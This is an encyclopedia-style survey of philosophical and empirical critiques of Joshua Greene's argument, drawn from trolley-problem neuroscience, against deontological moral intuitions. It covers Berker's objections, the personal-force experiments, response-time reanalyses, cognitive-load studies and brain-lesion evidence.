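# Critiques of Joshua Greene's argument from trolley neuroscience against deontological intuitions

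## The trolley cases and Greene's argument against deontological intuitions

Joshua Greene is an American psychologist and philosopher who studies how people make moral judgments. In work first published in 2001, he and his colleagues recorded volunteers' verdicts and scanned their brains as they considered short stories about harming one person to help others. Greene argued from such results that people have reason to distrust the intuitions behind deontology, a major family of moral theories, but no comparable reason to distrust the judgments behind its chief rival, consequentialism. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer drew much the same conclusion from the same experiments. Critics have attacked both the argument's logic and the psychological claims it relies on.

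### The switch and footbridge cases

The philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made the trolley cases famous. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, you can hit a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, you are standing on a bridge over the track next to a very large stranger, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push the stranger into its path, which will kill the stranger. Psychologists call cases like these sacrificial dilemmas.

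Most people accept turning the trolley and reject pushing the stranger. In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, Greene (2010) describes a later experiment in which only 31 percent of those who read the standard footbridge case approved of the push. Yet in both cases one person dies and five are saved, and philosophers have spent decades looking for a principle that would justify the different verdicts. One candidate, with roots in Aquinas and Kant, is that it is wrong to harm someone as a means of helping others. The stranger's body stops the trolley, whereas the person on the side track is merely in the way. Thomson answered with a variant in which the side track loops back to the main line, so that the trolley would still reach the five if it did not hit the one. Most people accept turning the trolley there too, although the victim's body is now needed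 to stop it. In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) recounts how nearly every proposed principle has run into a counterexample of this sort.

The early scanning studies used a slightly different version of the switch case, in which subjects read that they were driving the trolley and could hit a switch on the dashboard. Singer's summary has a bystander beside the track, and Greene's own summaries usually don't specify who hits the switch, as Berker noticed. Some philosophers think this matters. Thomson, for example, came to hold in 2008 that a driver may turn the trolley but a bystander may not. The difference has little effect on the usual split in verdicts, but strictly speaking the scans concern judgments about drivers.

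### Deontology, consequentialism and intuition

Consequentialism is the view that the moral value of an action depends, directly or indirectly, on its consequences alone, so people should aim for the best overall outcome for everyone concerned. Utilitarianism, which measures outcomes by well-being, is its best-known form. Deontology centres on moral rules, usually expressed as rights and duties. Deontologists care about consequences too, but they hold that morality sometimes forbids the action with the best results and sometimes lets people do less good than they could.

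Philosophers use "moral intuition" to mean, roughly, a natural, untutored judgment, such as that pushing the stranger seems wrong. Psychologists use "intuition" more narrowly, for the output of a mental process that a person cannot observe. For example, an eight-year-old can tell a man's face from a woman's without knowing which features distinguish them. Greene relies on this difference. He holds that the refusal to push is an intuition in both senses, whereas acceptance of the switch is an intuition only in the philosopher's sense, because it is a very short piece of reasoning about numbers.

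To study moral judgment in the laboratory, Greene needed a way to classify the verdicts of ordinary people, most of whom hold no moral theory. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, he treated deontology and consequentialism as names for two patterns of thinking that existed long before philosophers described them. On this view, philosophers could be mistaken about what deontology is, much as islanders who define water as a liquid could be mistaken about ice. A *characteristically consequentialist* judgment is easy to justify by the most basic consequentialist principles. A *characteristically deontological* judgment favours a typically deontological conclusion, for instance that an act is wrong despite its benefits. The labels apply to judgments rather than people, so Thomson, a deontologist, made a characteristically consequentialist judgment when she accepted turning the trolley.

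These definitions are not parallel, as Berker remarks. The consequentialist label depends on which principles support a judgment, and the deontological label on which verdict it reaches. Nearly all deontologists accept turning the trolley in the driver case, so a verdict that both camps share is labeled consequentialist. Greene's partial answer is that deontologists need "a lot of fancy philosophizing" to reach it. By 2014 he had also revised the wording. *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?* (Lott 2016) quotes the later version, in which each kind of judgment is natural to justify in one theory's terms and harder to justify in the other's. Even with this wording, a "yes" in the switch case doesn't show that someone rejects deontology. The two theories conflict only in cases like the footbridge case.

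### The dual-process theory

Greene explains what causes people to judge the two cases differently, not whether their judgments are justified. On his account, the thought of pushing someone to his death at close range triggers a strong negative emotion. The thought of hitting a switch triggers a much weaker one, which leaves people free to weigh harms against benefits. He generalises this into a dual-process theory of moral judgment, in which automatic emotional responses favour characteristically deontological judgments and controlled reasoning favours characteristically consequentialist ones. The two processes compete to determine a person's overall verdict.

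Greene calls a process emotional if it inclines a person automatically, and usually quickly, toward some behaviour. He calls a process "cognitive" (he keeps the quotation marks) if it works with neutral representations, which don't automatically incline a person toward any behaviour. He gives the example of a car. People sometimes need to approach cars and sometimes to avoid them, so it is useful to be able to think about a car without feeling an urge to do either. Reasoning, planning and impulse control draw heavily on neutral representations.

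The idea that reason and passion conflict was already commonplace when Hume wrote, but Greene pairs them with moral theories in a new way. The traditional picture ties Kant's ethics of duty to reason and consequentialism to the sentimentalism of Hume and Adam Smith. Greene instead ties deontological judgment mainly to emotion and consequentialist judgment mainly to reasoning. He suspects that all moral judgment has some emotional component, but that emotion in consequentialist judgment works like a currency, giving each consideration a certain weight, while emotion in deontological judgment works like an alarm. He also allows that someone could reach a deontological verdict by patiently applying Kant's categorical imperative, though he doubts that many people do.

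In the conference talk *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene (2013) compared the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are gut reactions, which are efficient but inflexible, and the manual mode is explicit reasoning, which is slow but can handle almost anything. A camera's portrait setting works because its makers drew on the trial and error of earlier photographers. Gut reactions likewise draw on trial and error, in a person's own life, in a culture, or among the ancestors whose genes the person carries. Greene therefore expects gut reactions to do well on familiar moral problems and badly on fundamentally new ones.

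### The imaging studies of 2001 and 2004

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygenated blood in the brain, which most researchers accept as a fairly accurate guide to where neural activity rises. Because the signal is noisy, Greene's team would have learned very little from comparing one footbridge story with one trolley story. They needed many dilemmas of each kind and a rule for sorting them.

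Their rule classed a dilemma as *personal* if it met three conditions:

- one could reasonably expect the action to cause serious bodily harm;
- the harm would fall on a particular person, or on members of a particular group;
- the harm would not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else.

The team's slogan for this was "me hurt you". "Hurt" covers assault but not insider trading, "you" requires a victim one can picture as an individual, and "me" requires the agent to start the harm rather than merely redirect it. Pushing the stranger meets all three conditions. Turning the trolley fails the "me" condition, because it redirects a trolley that was already going to kill somebody. Independent coders applied the conditions and classified any moral dilemma that failed one of them as *impersonal*. The team presented the rule as a first attempt, and Greene later gave it up.

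Greene, Sommerville, Nystrom and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment*, scanned two groups of nine people. The first group judged 14 personal, 19 impersonal and 20 nonmoral dilemmas. For the second group, the researchers revised the personal set to remove a possible confound, which brought it to 22. The nonmoral dilemmas served as a baseline and could be very easy. One asked whether to steer a turnip harvester down the path with more turnips. Subjects had up to 46 seconds to read each dilemma, shown over three screens, and press a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Greene, Nystrom, Engell and colleagues (2004), in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, then gave 32 new subjects nearly the same set (22 personal, 18 impersonal, 20 nonmoral) and pooled their data with the second group's, for 41 people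 in all.

The main result fitted the theory. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in several regions that neuroscientists associate with emotion and social thinking: the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and the superior temporal sulcus, and in the larger 2004 sample the amygdala as well. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the parietal lobe, which researchers link to working memory and abstract reasoning. (The team also reported that people took longer to approve of personal harms than to reject them, a finding that Greene now concedes lends the theory no support.)

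The 2004 study came closer to showing what happens when two people answer the same dilemma differently, which that comparison between kinds of dilemma does not show by itself. It separated hard personal dilemmas, where people answered slowly, from easy ones. In a hard one, you are hiding from enemy soldiers with other villagers, and only by smothering your baby can you keep its crying from giving everyone away. In an easy one, a teenage girl considers killing her unwanted newborn, and the subjects quickly and unanimously condemned the killing. The hard dilemmas brought more activity in the "cognitive" regions and in the anterior cingulate cortex, where Greene's team took the activity as a sign of conflict between competing responses. Within the hard dilemmas, the "cognitive" regions were more active when people approved of the killing than when they rejected it. This is better evidence that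 reasoning lies behind consequentialist answers than the difference between hard and easy dilemmas is.

### From psychology to ethics

Greene and Singer use a debunking argument to draw ethical conclusions from psychological findings that do not by themselves bear on what anyone ought to do. Such an argument explains how people came to hold a belief in a way that makes the belief less trustworthy. Greene gives the example of a friend, Alice, who reports on her many dates. She praises one man's wit and complains of another's self-absorption, but she has liked every man who is at least six foot four and nobody shorter. We can doubt her explanations without examining each one, because height predicts her verdicts and has nothing to do with the reasons she gives. Greene thinks deontologists are in the same position, because their emotional responses predict their judgments but they explain those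 judgments by appealing to rights.

Greene and Singer offer an evolutionary explanation. Violence at close quarters goes far back in the primate lineage, well before humans could reason abstractly. Creatures who could hurt one another but needed one another to survive would plausibly have evolved strong, simple aversions to it. Killing by switch is far too recent to have produced a similar aversion. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, gives the same explanation, describing ancestors who could only hit, push, strangle or club one another. He says it makes no moral difference that one way of killing was available a million years ago and another only in the last two centuries.

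Berker sets aside several cruder arguments, including one that appeals to evolution alone, and reconstructs what he takes to be the best one. He calls it the argument from morally irrelevant factors. In slightly shortened form it runs:

- **P1.** The emotional processing behind deontological intuitions responds to whatever makes a dilemma personal.
- **P2.** Whatever makes a dilemma personal is morally irrelevant.
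- **C1.** So the emotional processing behind deontological intuitions responds to morally irrelevant factors.
- **C2.** So deontological intuitions, unlike consequentialist ones, have no genuine normative force.

P1 is a claim for psychologists to test. P2 is a moral claim, which no brain scan could establish. Greene and Singer both accept this, and because P2 is a moral premise, the argument does not try to derive an "ought" from an "is". In C2, having no normative force means counting for nothing when people decide what is right or which moral theory to believe.

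Greene calls this a fair formulation, with reservations. The technical meaning of "personal" has changed since 2001, and he finds the phrase "consequentialist intuitions" misleading, for the reason given above about hidden processes. His main reservation is about C2. He would claim only that the findings give people some reason to doubt whether deontological judgments are reliable, and no matching reason to doubt consequentialist ones. This claim is much weaker than C2, since a judgment of doubtful reliability can carry some weight. But it still compares the two kinds of judgment, so a critic could defeat it by showing that the same doubt applies to consequentialist judgments.

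Singer goes further and regards pushing the stranger as the rational answer, because one death is a lesser tragedy than five. He answers the objection that this judgment is also an intuition by saying that it may be a rational one, which does not seem to be a product of evolution. He likens it to Henry Sidgwick's axiom that, from the point of view of the universe, no one person's good matters more than another's. Singer also criticizes John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which philosophers adjust their theories and their considered judgments until the two fit. He sees little point in fitting a theory to judgments produced by evolution.

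Greene, too, intends the argument to apply beyond trolley cases. People feel bound to rescue a child drowning in front of them but not to save a distant one by giving to charity, and they want wrongdoers to suffer even when punishment does no good. Greene thinks that emotion explains both patterns and that the theories of duty and desert philosophers build on them are largely rationalization.

Whether Greene's argument succeeds depends on three questions. The first is whether, if emotion drives the refusal to push, it follows that the refusal deserves less trust than the willingness to turn the trolley. The second is whether the two-process account, on which Greene relies heavily, is true. The third is whether people who say that the one may be sacrificed, an answer psychologists often label "utilitarian", are expressing concern for the greater good or only less reluctance to do harm.

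## Philosophical analysis: Berker's objections and Greene's replies

Berker argues that even if Greene's two-process account is roughly right, and emotion does lie behind most people's refusal to push the stranger, the brain data give no reason to trust one kind of moral judgment over another. He presents Greene and Singer with a dilemma. They might infer that a judgment is unreliable because it comes from emotion, a mental shortcut or evolution, but Berker thinks all three inferences are bad. Or they might add a judgment of their own about which features of a case matter morally. This makes a better argument, but the argument then depends on the added judgment, and they could leave out the brain data.

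### Three bad arguments

The crudest inference is that deontological intuitions deserve no weight because emotion produces them. This inference requires a reason to think that emotion makes moral judgment unreliable, but a long philosophical tradition holds that emotions help people notice what matters.

A more careful version of the argument treats emotional responses as heuristics, rules of thumb that often produce mistakes in other areas. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky could show that heuristics caused mistakes because they could check people's answers against logic and probability theory. The footbridge case has no agreed answer, so anyone who attributes the refusal to push to a faulty heuristic assumes what is in dispute. Some heuristics also never fail, such as adding up a number's digits to see whether it divides by three. People who judge acts by their consequences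 must use heuristics too, since nobody works out all the effects of an act.

The third inference relies on the evolutionary story about violence at close quarters. But evolution also shaped, directly or indirectly, the capacities people use to weigh consequences and to do mathematics. Someone might try to show that consequentialist intuitions had to be true to help our ancestors reproduce, while deontological ones did not. Berker doesn't see how anyone could show this, and brain scans would not contribute to the argument.

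Greene agrees that all three fail as deductions, but he still thinks that, empirically, judgments with emotional or evolutionary origins are more likely to depend on something irrelevant. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, warns of a similar mistake. Psychologists who study logical puzzles often associate deliberate thinking with correct answers, so people who hear that deliberate thinking produces utilitarian judgments may conclude that those judgments are correct. De Neys disputes both the association and the claim that deliberate thinking produces utilitarian judgments.

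### The Lazy Susan case and the personal-force experiment

The remaining argument, from morally irrelevant factors, discounts deontological intuitions because they respond to whatever makes a harm personal. Berker has four worries about this argument, and the first is a doubt that deontological intuitions do respond to that factor. The philosopher Frances Kamm devised a case in which a runaway trolley is heading toward five people seated on a giant lazy Susan, a revolving tray. You can push the tray to swing the five out of the way, but it will then ram into a bystander and kill him. Kamm judges that you may push, which is a characteristically consequentialist verdict. Yet pushing would start a new threat that does serious bodily harm to a particular person, so the case meets all three conditions that Greene's team set in 2001 for a personal dilemma.

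The team had modelled those conditions on a solution to the trolley problem that Thomson proposed in 1985, and Kamm had devised the Lazy Susan case as a counterexample to that solution. Berker infers that it will be about as hard to say exactly what deontological intuitions respond to as it has been to find a principle that justifies them.

Greene now relies on a later experiment instead of the 2001 conditions. In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Greene, Cushman and colleagues asked separate groups of people about four versions of the footbridge case, which differ only in how the agent drops the stranger into the trolley's path to save the five.

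| How the agent makes the stranger fall | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | 59% |
| Opens the trapdoor with a switch some way off | 63% |

Approval did not reliably change when the agent pushed with a pole instead of hands, or when the switch was moved away from the footbridge, so neither touching the victim nor distance explains people's objections. Approval nearly doubled when a switch replaced the push. The team called the decisive factor personal force, meaning force that reaches the victim directly from the agent's muscles. Berker objected that people who doubted the plan would work were also more likely to reject it. Greene replied that the analysis had accounted for these doubts, and that doing so narrowed the gap between the standard switch and footbridge cases by only about 10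 percent.

The team also found that personal force made an act seem less acceptable only when the agent intended the harm. In the Lazy Susan case, the bystander's death is a side effect of moving the tray, so this finding fits Kamm's verdict, and the new account handles the case better than the old one did.

But it also strengthens Berker's next worry, that the features people really respond to may matter morally. He accuses Greene of a shell game, because Greene sorts cases by a technical definition but uses the looser idea of harm "up close and personal" when he asks whether the difference matters. No reasonable philosopher thinks a killer's distance from the victim matters in itself, but whether the killer starts a new threat or redirects an old one might well matter.

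Greene replies that personal force is the only difference between the pole and trapdoor versions that could matter morally, and that hardly anyone thinks it does. Greene (2016) imagines a friend who phones from the trolley tracks for moral advice, and argues that you would not say it depends on whether the friend has to push the man or can use a switch.

This is convincing about personal force, but personal force explains only part of the disapproval. Even with the distant switch, 37 percent did not approve, compared with 69 percent when the agent pushed by hand. On these figures, removing personal force eliminates a little under half of the disapproval. The same experiments showed that people also object more when the agent harms the victim as a means, a factor many deontologists consider morally relevant. Greene answers that sensitivity to a relevant factor doesn't undo the distortion from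 an irrelevant one. He also suspects that the means distinction is a by-product of how the brain represents actions, but the four approval rates cannot support that further hypothesis.

### Do consequentialist judgments have faults of their own?

Berker points out that a deontologist can bring a similar charge against consequentialist judgments, that they ignore things that matter. One of these is the separateness of persons, the idea that each person has only one life to lead, so a benefit to five people does not compensate the one who dies. Königs (2018), in *On the normative insignificance of neuroscience and dual-process theory*, gives a more everyday example, a switch case in which the person on the side track is your own child. Counting deaths gives the same answer as before, but many people would say that it leaves out something important.

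Greene replies that consequentialists know what they are responding to, which in trolley cases is the number of deaths. That number is the same whether the agent uses a pole or a trapdoor, so consequentialist reasoning can't explain why people treat those versions differently. He adds that deontologists need their intuitions about cases because they build theories to fit those intuitions. A consequentialist can say "so much the worse for our intuitions" when a verdict is counterintuitive.

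None of this answers the deontologist's complaint that counting deaths leaves out the separateness of persons. Showing that it also leaves out personal force doesn't address that complaint. Königs points out another problem with the reply. Even if all the mistaken responses are gut responses, it doesn't follow that they are mistaken because they are gut responses, and deliberate judgments could go wrong in their own way.

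Kumar and Campbell (2012) identified one advantage of Greene's argument in *On the Normative Significance of Experimental Moral Psychology*. Deontologists accept his premise that personal force is irrelevant, whereas the parallel argument against utilitarians relies on kinship mattering in itself, which utilitarians deny. Greene can therefore hope to persuade his opponents, while the parallel argument mostly restates an existing disagreement. Königs agrees, and thinks Berker was unfair to say that Greene had not advanced the debate. But he also thinks utilitarians still owe an answer to the many people who find it implausible to leave out factors such as kinship.

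### What work does the science do?

Berker's most pressing worry is that the neuroscience contributes nothing to the argument. The argument is just as plausible without the word "emotional" in its first premise, and it would be just as plausible if a single mental faculty produced both deontological and consequentialist judgments. It depends on which features people respond to and whether those features matter morally.

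Greene replies that Berker has run two claims together. The argument does need its moral premise, but it does not follow that the science does no work. He compares an argument about juries in death-penalty cases:

- The defendant's race affects the decisions of capital juries.
- Capital juries ought to treat race as irrelevant.
- So capital juries make at least some unfair decisions.

It would be odd to call the research behind the first line idle merely because the second line is a moral judgment. The trolley argument has the same form:

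- Personal force strongly influences people's judgments about trolley problems.
- Personal force is irrelevant to whether such acts are morally acceptable.
- So at least one morally irrelevant factor strongly influences these judgments, and they are at least somewhat unreliable.

This is a good argument, and its first premise comes from an experiment. But the experiment was a questionnaire, so the argument doesn't depend on brain scans. Greene accepts this and says the debate was never really about neuroscience. In his view, brain data matter because they support the two-process theory, which is supposed to show why consequentialist judgments escape the same charge. Königs thinks this concedes much of Berker's point, since Berker was criticizing the neuroscience and the two-process theory, not survey research.

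Greene also offers an example in which science challenges a value, since one might say that the jury research only helps people apply a value they already hold. A half-brother and half-sister meet as adults, fall in love, and make sure that they cannot conceive. If people feel revulsion at incest because it used to produce children with genetic diseases, the revulsion seems to deserve little weight here, because this couple runs no such risk. Greene concludes that if the relationship does no harm, and nobody can find a reason against it that does not rest on intuition, we have no reason to think it wrong.

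Lott replies that looking for reasons is enough to settle the matter. If someone finds a good reason to condemn all incest, the evolutionary story does not weaken that reason. If nobody can, people should probably stop condemning it, whatever the origin of their revulsion. This seems too quick, because many philosophers give an intuition some weight even before anyone can explain it, and for them a discrediting origin would be a reason to give it less weight.

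### Overreaction or underreaction?

The trolley argument's conclusion is about people's trolley judgments in general, not deontological ones in particular. If personal force is irrelevant, people should judge the push and the trapdoor alike, but they could be objecting too much to the push or too little to the trapdoor. Someone who disapproves of the sacrifice in all four versions of the footbridge case is no more influenced by personal force than someone who approves of it in all four. Kumar and Campbell raised this difficulty, and Greene asked in 2014 whether people are oversensitive in the footbridge case or undersensitive in the switch case.

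Cushman and Greene (2011) quote a participant who seems to have suspected an underreaction. After noticing the role of force, this person wrote that they had been "fooled" because pulling a line had seemed more passive. One comment is weak evidence, but Thomson made a similar correction when she changed her mind about the bystander. Kumar and Campbell conclude that Greene's research, if accurate, undermines attempts to reconcile the opposing verdicts but does not debunk deontology. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, likewise accept the argument as sound but think it has no specific moral implications. They add that a result about trolley cases doesn't automatically extend to other deontological judgments, such as those about keeping promises.

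### The indirect route

In a 2014 article with the same title as his talk on point-and-shoot morality, Greene tried to say which judgments are at fault. He called the kind of argument discussed so far the "direct route" and added an "indirect route", which runs roughly as follows:

- Automatic emotional responses mainly support deontological judgments, and conscious reasoning mainly supports consequentialist ones.
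- On unfamiliar moral problems, people ought to rely less on automatic responses and more on conscious reasoning.
- Trolley cases are unfamiliar, and so are problems such as climate change and global poverty.
- So on these problems people should trust consequentialist judgments more than deontological ones.

Greene calls the second line the No Cognitive Miracles Principle. It rests on the idea behind his camera comparison, that gut responses need trial and error to become reliable, as when people learn to fear hot stoves by touching them. Without it, they would be reliable only by a "cognitive miracle". If the argument works, it closes the gap, because the refusal to push is a gut response to an unfamiliar problem. The first premise has to be settled by laboratory evidence, and critics grant it in most of their philosophical objections.

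Greene calls a problem unfamiliar if people have inadequate evolutionary, cultural or personal experience with it. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, asks how much experience is adequate. Greene counts learning to drive as unfamiliar, but a learner can already judge distances and read signs, and has usually spent years as a passenger. At the other extreme, every decision differs a little from all earlier ones. Dale finds no threshold between the two that would hold for everyone. Climate change, for example, may be quite familiar to a daughter of climate scientists and new to her friend. Greene suggests two signs of an unfamiliar problem: it arises from recent cultural developments, or people disagree about what to do without seeming to disagree about the facts. Dale answers that people disagree about familiar problems too.

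A principle can be sound even if its boundary is vague. The word "inadequate" is a bigger problem, because to know that people's experience is inadequate for the footbridge case, one must already have some idea of whether their gut responses to it are right. Greene's own evolutionary account makes matters worse. On that account, killing by switch is new, so we should expect the weak reaction to the switch to be badly calibrated, not the strong reaction to the push. People would then be underreacting to the switch, which is the possibility the indirect route needs to rule out.

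Königs doubts that trial and error teaches people much about morality, even on familiar problems. Natural selection favours whatever helps creatures reproduce, and people who make a wrong moral judgment don't get a clear signal of their error, as they do when they burn a hand. He also argues that the indirect route presupposes a goal. Deontologists and utilitarians can agree that climate change is a problem and look for the best way to solve it, but in the footbridge case they disagree about what would count as a solution. So even if Greene gives people reason to distrust their gut response, he hasn't shown that deliberate reasoning would lead them to decide by counting deaths. Sackris and Dale similarly argue that even if the two-process theory is true, it gives no clear grounds for preferring one system to the other.

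### Reasons for deontology that don't depend on cases

Deontologists can reason deliberately too, and many do so professionally. Greene replies that their reasoning mostly organises conclusions they have already reached intuitively. His main example is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that intended harm is harder to justify than equal harm that is merely foreseen. In one experiment, philosophers were more likely to endorse the doctrine if they had read a case like the switch case first. Greene takes this to show that they adjust their principles to fit their verdicts.

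Lott notes that this charge of rationalization differs from the earlier one. Alice, in Greene's dating example, did not know that height determined her preferences. But Greene now accepts that people's verdicts depend partly on whether the victim serves as a means, so a deontologist who cites that distinction is citing a real cause. Greene's remaining charge is that the doctrine only summarises intuitions. Lott agrees that a mere summary would be a poor defence, but says Greene overlooks the better defences that philosophers have offered.

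Warren Quinn, for example, argued that someone who harms people as a means treats them as material for his own plans, which violates an ideal of a community of equals where nobody has to serve purposes he cannot share. Ralph Wedgwood argued that the reasons against an act are stronger the more closely the agent's agency is involved in its bad results, and that it is more involved in intended results than in merely foreseen ones. Joshua Stuchlik, in *Has Cognitive Science Debunked Deontology?* (2021), defends the doctrine by appeal to solidarity and argues that Greene's debunking does not undermine this defence. Lott argues that if any such defence succeeds, it doesn't matter that gut feelings also support the doctrine, and that if they all fail, the doctrine is in trouble whether or not the two-process theory is true.

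Greene could answer that gut feelings also make these defences attractive. Lott replies that nothing in the data shows this, which is right, but it does not rule the suspicion out. Consequentialists face a similar question about their own starting point, which is that everyone's good counts equally and more good is always better. As Königs notes, Greene accepts that utilitarianism also rests on intuitions, though about general principles rather than particular acts. Choosing between the consequentialist starting point and Quinn's ideal requires deciding which is the more convincing moral idea, and the experiments do not test that.

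### Neuroscience as a source of hints

Berker does leave neuroscience a modest role. Suppose a brain region becomes active when people consider cases that usually draw deontological verdicts, and the same region helps them tell intentional from unintentional acts in nonmoral tasks. Researchers would then have a reason to test whether people are responding to intention in the moral cases. Once they knew, the brain data would play no further part in deciding whether intention matters morally.

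Berker thinks the same holds even in the most favourable case he can imagine, where one brain region is active both during an obvious blunder in logic and when people have a certain moral intuition. People should keep the intuition if it has nothing to do with the blunder. Nobody would start killing babies because the judgment that infanticide is wrong shared a brain region with a logical fallacy. If the intuition turns out to rest on the same confusion, people should give it up because of the confusion, not because of the scan. Berker compares the scan to a friend's suggestion to try a particular theorem in a proof. The suggestion may be very useful, but whether the proof works does not depend on the friend's authority.

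## Brain and laboratory studies: is the two-process account true?

If people refuse to push because of an automatic emotional response, and approve only by reasoning their way past it, approving should take longer than refusing. In 2001, Greene's team reported that across the personal dilemmas, people took an average of 6.8 seconds to answer "appropriate" and 5.0 seconds to answer "inappropriate". The impersonal dilemmas, where people should have little emotion to override, showed no comparable gap. Greene and Singer both relied heavily on these times when they argued for the two-process account.

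### Response times

The team had pooled the answers from all the personal dilemmas, and pooling can produce a gap in response times that doesn't exist in any single dilemma. Suppose 100 people judge two cases. In the easy case, 5 approve and 95 refuse, and everyone takes 3 seconds. In the hard case, 50 approve and 50 refuse, and everyone takes 7 seconds. Most of the approvals come from the hard case, so they average about 6.6 seconds, while most of the refusals come from the easy case and average about 4.4 seconds. Yet within each case, the people who approved took no longer than the people who refused.

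The dilemmas in Greene's 2001 study included several easy cases. In one, a young architect considers pushing a despicable boss off a building to be rid of him. Almost everyone quickly said no. The killing has no compelling utilitarian rationale, so the speed of their answers is not evidence of how people weigh one life against five. In *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009) went back to the original data and found no difference in response time among the dilemmas with a real conflict between saving more people and not doing harm.

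In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) accepts that the original effect was an "artifact" and praises the reanalysis, but he rejects Berker's charge that the original test was "statistically invalid". The test treated the participants as a random sample, which is a standard way to check whether a result would hold for other participants. Greene says his team should also have run an item analysis, which treats the dilemmas as the sample and checks whether the result would hold for other dilemmas. The test was legitimate, as Greene says, but Berker is right that the data don't show what the team took them to show.

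Berker also counts the missing gap as evidence against the theory, which predicted one. In later data, people who often approved of sacrifices were faster to approve than to refuse, while people who seldom approved were faster to refuse. Greene suggests that some additional process may speed up the frequent approvers, which could explain the missing gap. A simpler explanation is that people are quick to give whichever answer comes naturally to them.

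In *Rethinking Moral Judgment*, Christensen and Gomila (2026) describe results that fit the simpler explanation. With colleagues, they had rewritten Greene's dilemmas to control for whether the harm was intended, whether it was avoidable and whether the agent stood to benefit. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "I don't do it" to "I do it". Firm refusals and firm acceptances were both fast, and answers near the middle were slow, whether the harm was personal or impersonal. Christensen and Gomila conclude that a slow answer indicates conflict, but not necessarily reasoning about consequences.

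### The cognitive-load study

Greene's team ran another study in 2008, partly because the 2001 response times had turned out to be misleading. They used only dilemmas in which the harm had a clear utilitarian rationale and people tended to disagree. Participants answered some of these while doing a distracting digit-search task. If approving the harm depends on controlled reasoning, the distraction should interfere with approving but not with refusing. It slowed people down when they approved and had no reliable effect on how quickly they refused. An item analysis showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

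However, the distraction did not make people approve less often. Berker calls this a "troubling piece of counterevidence". Greene answers that the study merely failed to produce an even stronger result. His team had speculated that participants were trying to "push through" the interference. The philosophers Adina Roskies and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objected that this explanation makes sense only if participants already knew they wanted to reach the utilitarian answer.

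Greene is right that the slower approvals need an explanation, and his theory provides one. But his ethical argument also requires that reasoning leads people to approve, and a distraction that leaves the number of approvals unchanged gives no evidence of that.

Later experiments have had conflicting results. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) reviews several in which people who had to memorise patterns of dots or strings of digits approved of fewer sacrifices. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), Tinghög and colleagues found no reliable effect of time pressure or cognitive load. In their larger experiment, with about 1,100 people, participants gave the utilitarian answer 48.6 percent of the time under time pressure and 45.3 percent of the time when they had to wait. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction to what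 Greene's theory predicts.

### Emotion on both sides

The brain scans don't divide neatly into emotion and reasoning either. In the 2004 study, people who approved of a sacrifice in the hard personal dilemmas showed more activity in the posterior cingulate, a region the team associated with emotion. Greene's team responded that, like Hume, they suspected that all action has some emotional basis. Berker thinks it is risky for them to appeal to Hume, who held that the passions drive moral judgment entirely and that reason only serves them. On that view, emotion and reason don't compete. Greene could instead rely on his contrast between alarm-like and currency-like emotions, but Berker finds no evidence for it beyond Greene's introspection.

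Greene replies that the paper reported 43 imaging results, many hard to interpret, and that the posterior cingulate is also involved in many cognitive tasks. He puts more weight on the activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which the theory had predicted. It would be unreasonable to reject the theory because of one ambiguous region. But the team had also counted posterior cingulate activity as a sign of emotion when people read personal dilemmas, and that evidence is weaker too if the region is involved in many cognitive tasks.

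Changing people's moods tests Greene's theory more directly. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno found that people were more likely to approve of pushing the stranger after watching a comedy clip than after watching part of a dull documentary. This fits the theory, since a good mood might weaken the aversion to pushing. But another experiment, which Christensen and Gomila cite, found that disgust made people less willing to approve of harm and anger made them more willing. Emotion can therefore lead people toward either answer.

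### Patients with brain damage

Greene considers a 2007 study by Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues the strongest support for his theory. They tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for emotion. In dilemmas like the footbridge case, the patients approved of the sacrifice about five times as often as the comparison subjects. Two other laboratories obtained similar results. In one of their studies, patients with frontotemporal dementia, which impairs emotion, were three times as likely as others to approve of pushing the stranger.

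The neuroscientists Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza objected that some of the 2007 patients also had damage to part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, so the study did not isolate the effect of losing emotion. Greene answered, persuasively, that the patients did well on five tests of cognitive ability and had an average IQ of 106. All six responded weakly to emotional stimuli and had moderate to severe impairments of empathy. The patients in the two other studies had no observable damage to the dorsolateral region. Together, the studies make it likely that emotion contributes to the usual refusal to push.

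They are much weaker evidence that reasoning produces approval. The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, stresses that either of these claims could be true without the other. He cites a study in which patients with ventromedial damage approved of sacrifices faster than healthy people did. If they can approve so quickly, approval doesn't require slow, effortful thought. Many of these patients also have damage in the area that was more active when Greene's healthy subjects approved, so the activity there probably isn't the weighing of costs and benefits itself.

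Berker also objects to using these patients in an ethical argument. Greene wants people to give less weight to certain emotional responses, which would make them more like the patients, and many patients with this kind of damage make disastrous decisions in their own lives. A 2018 review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, reports that such patients tend to judge acts by their outcomes and neglect intentions, so they judge attempted and accidental harms abnormally.

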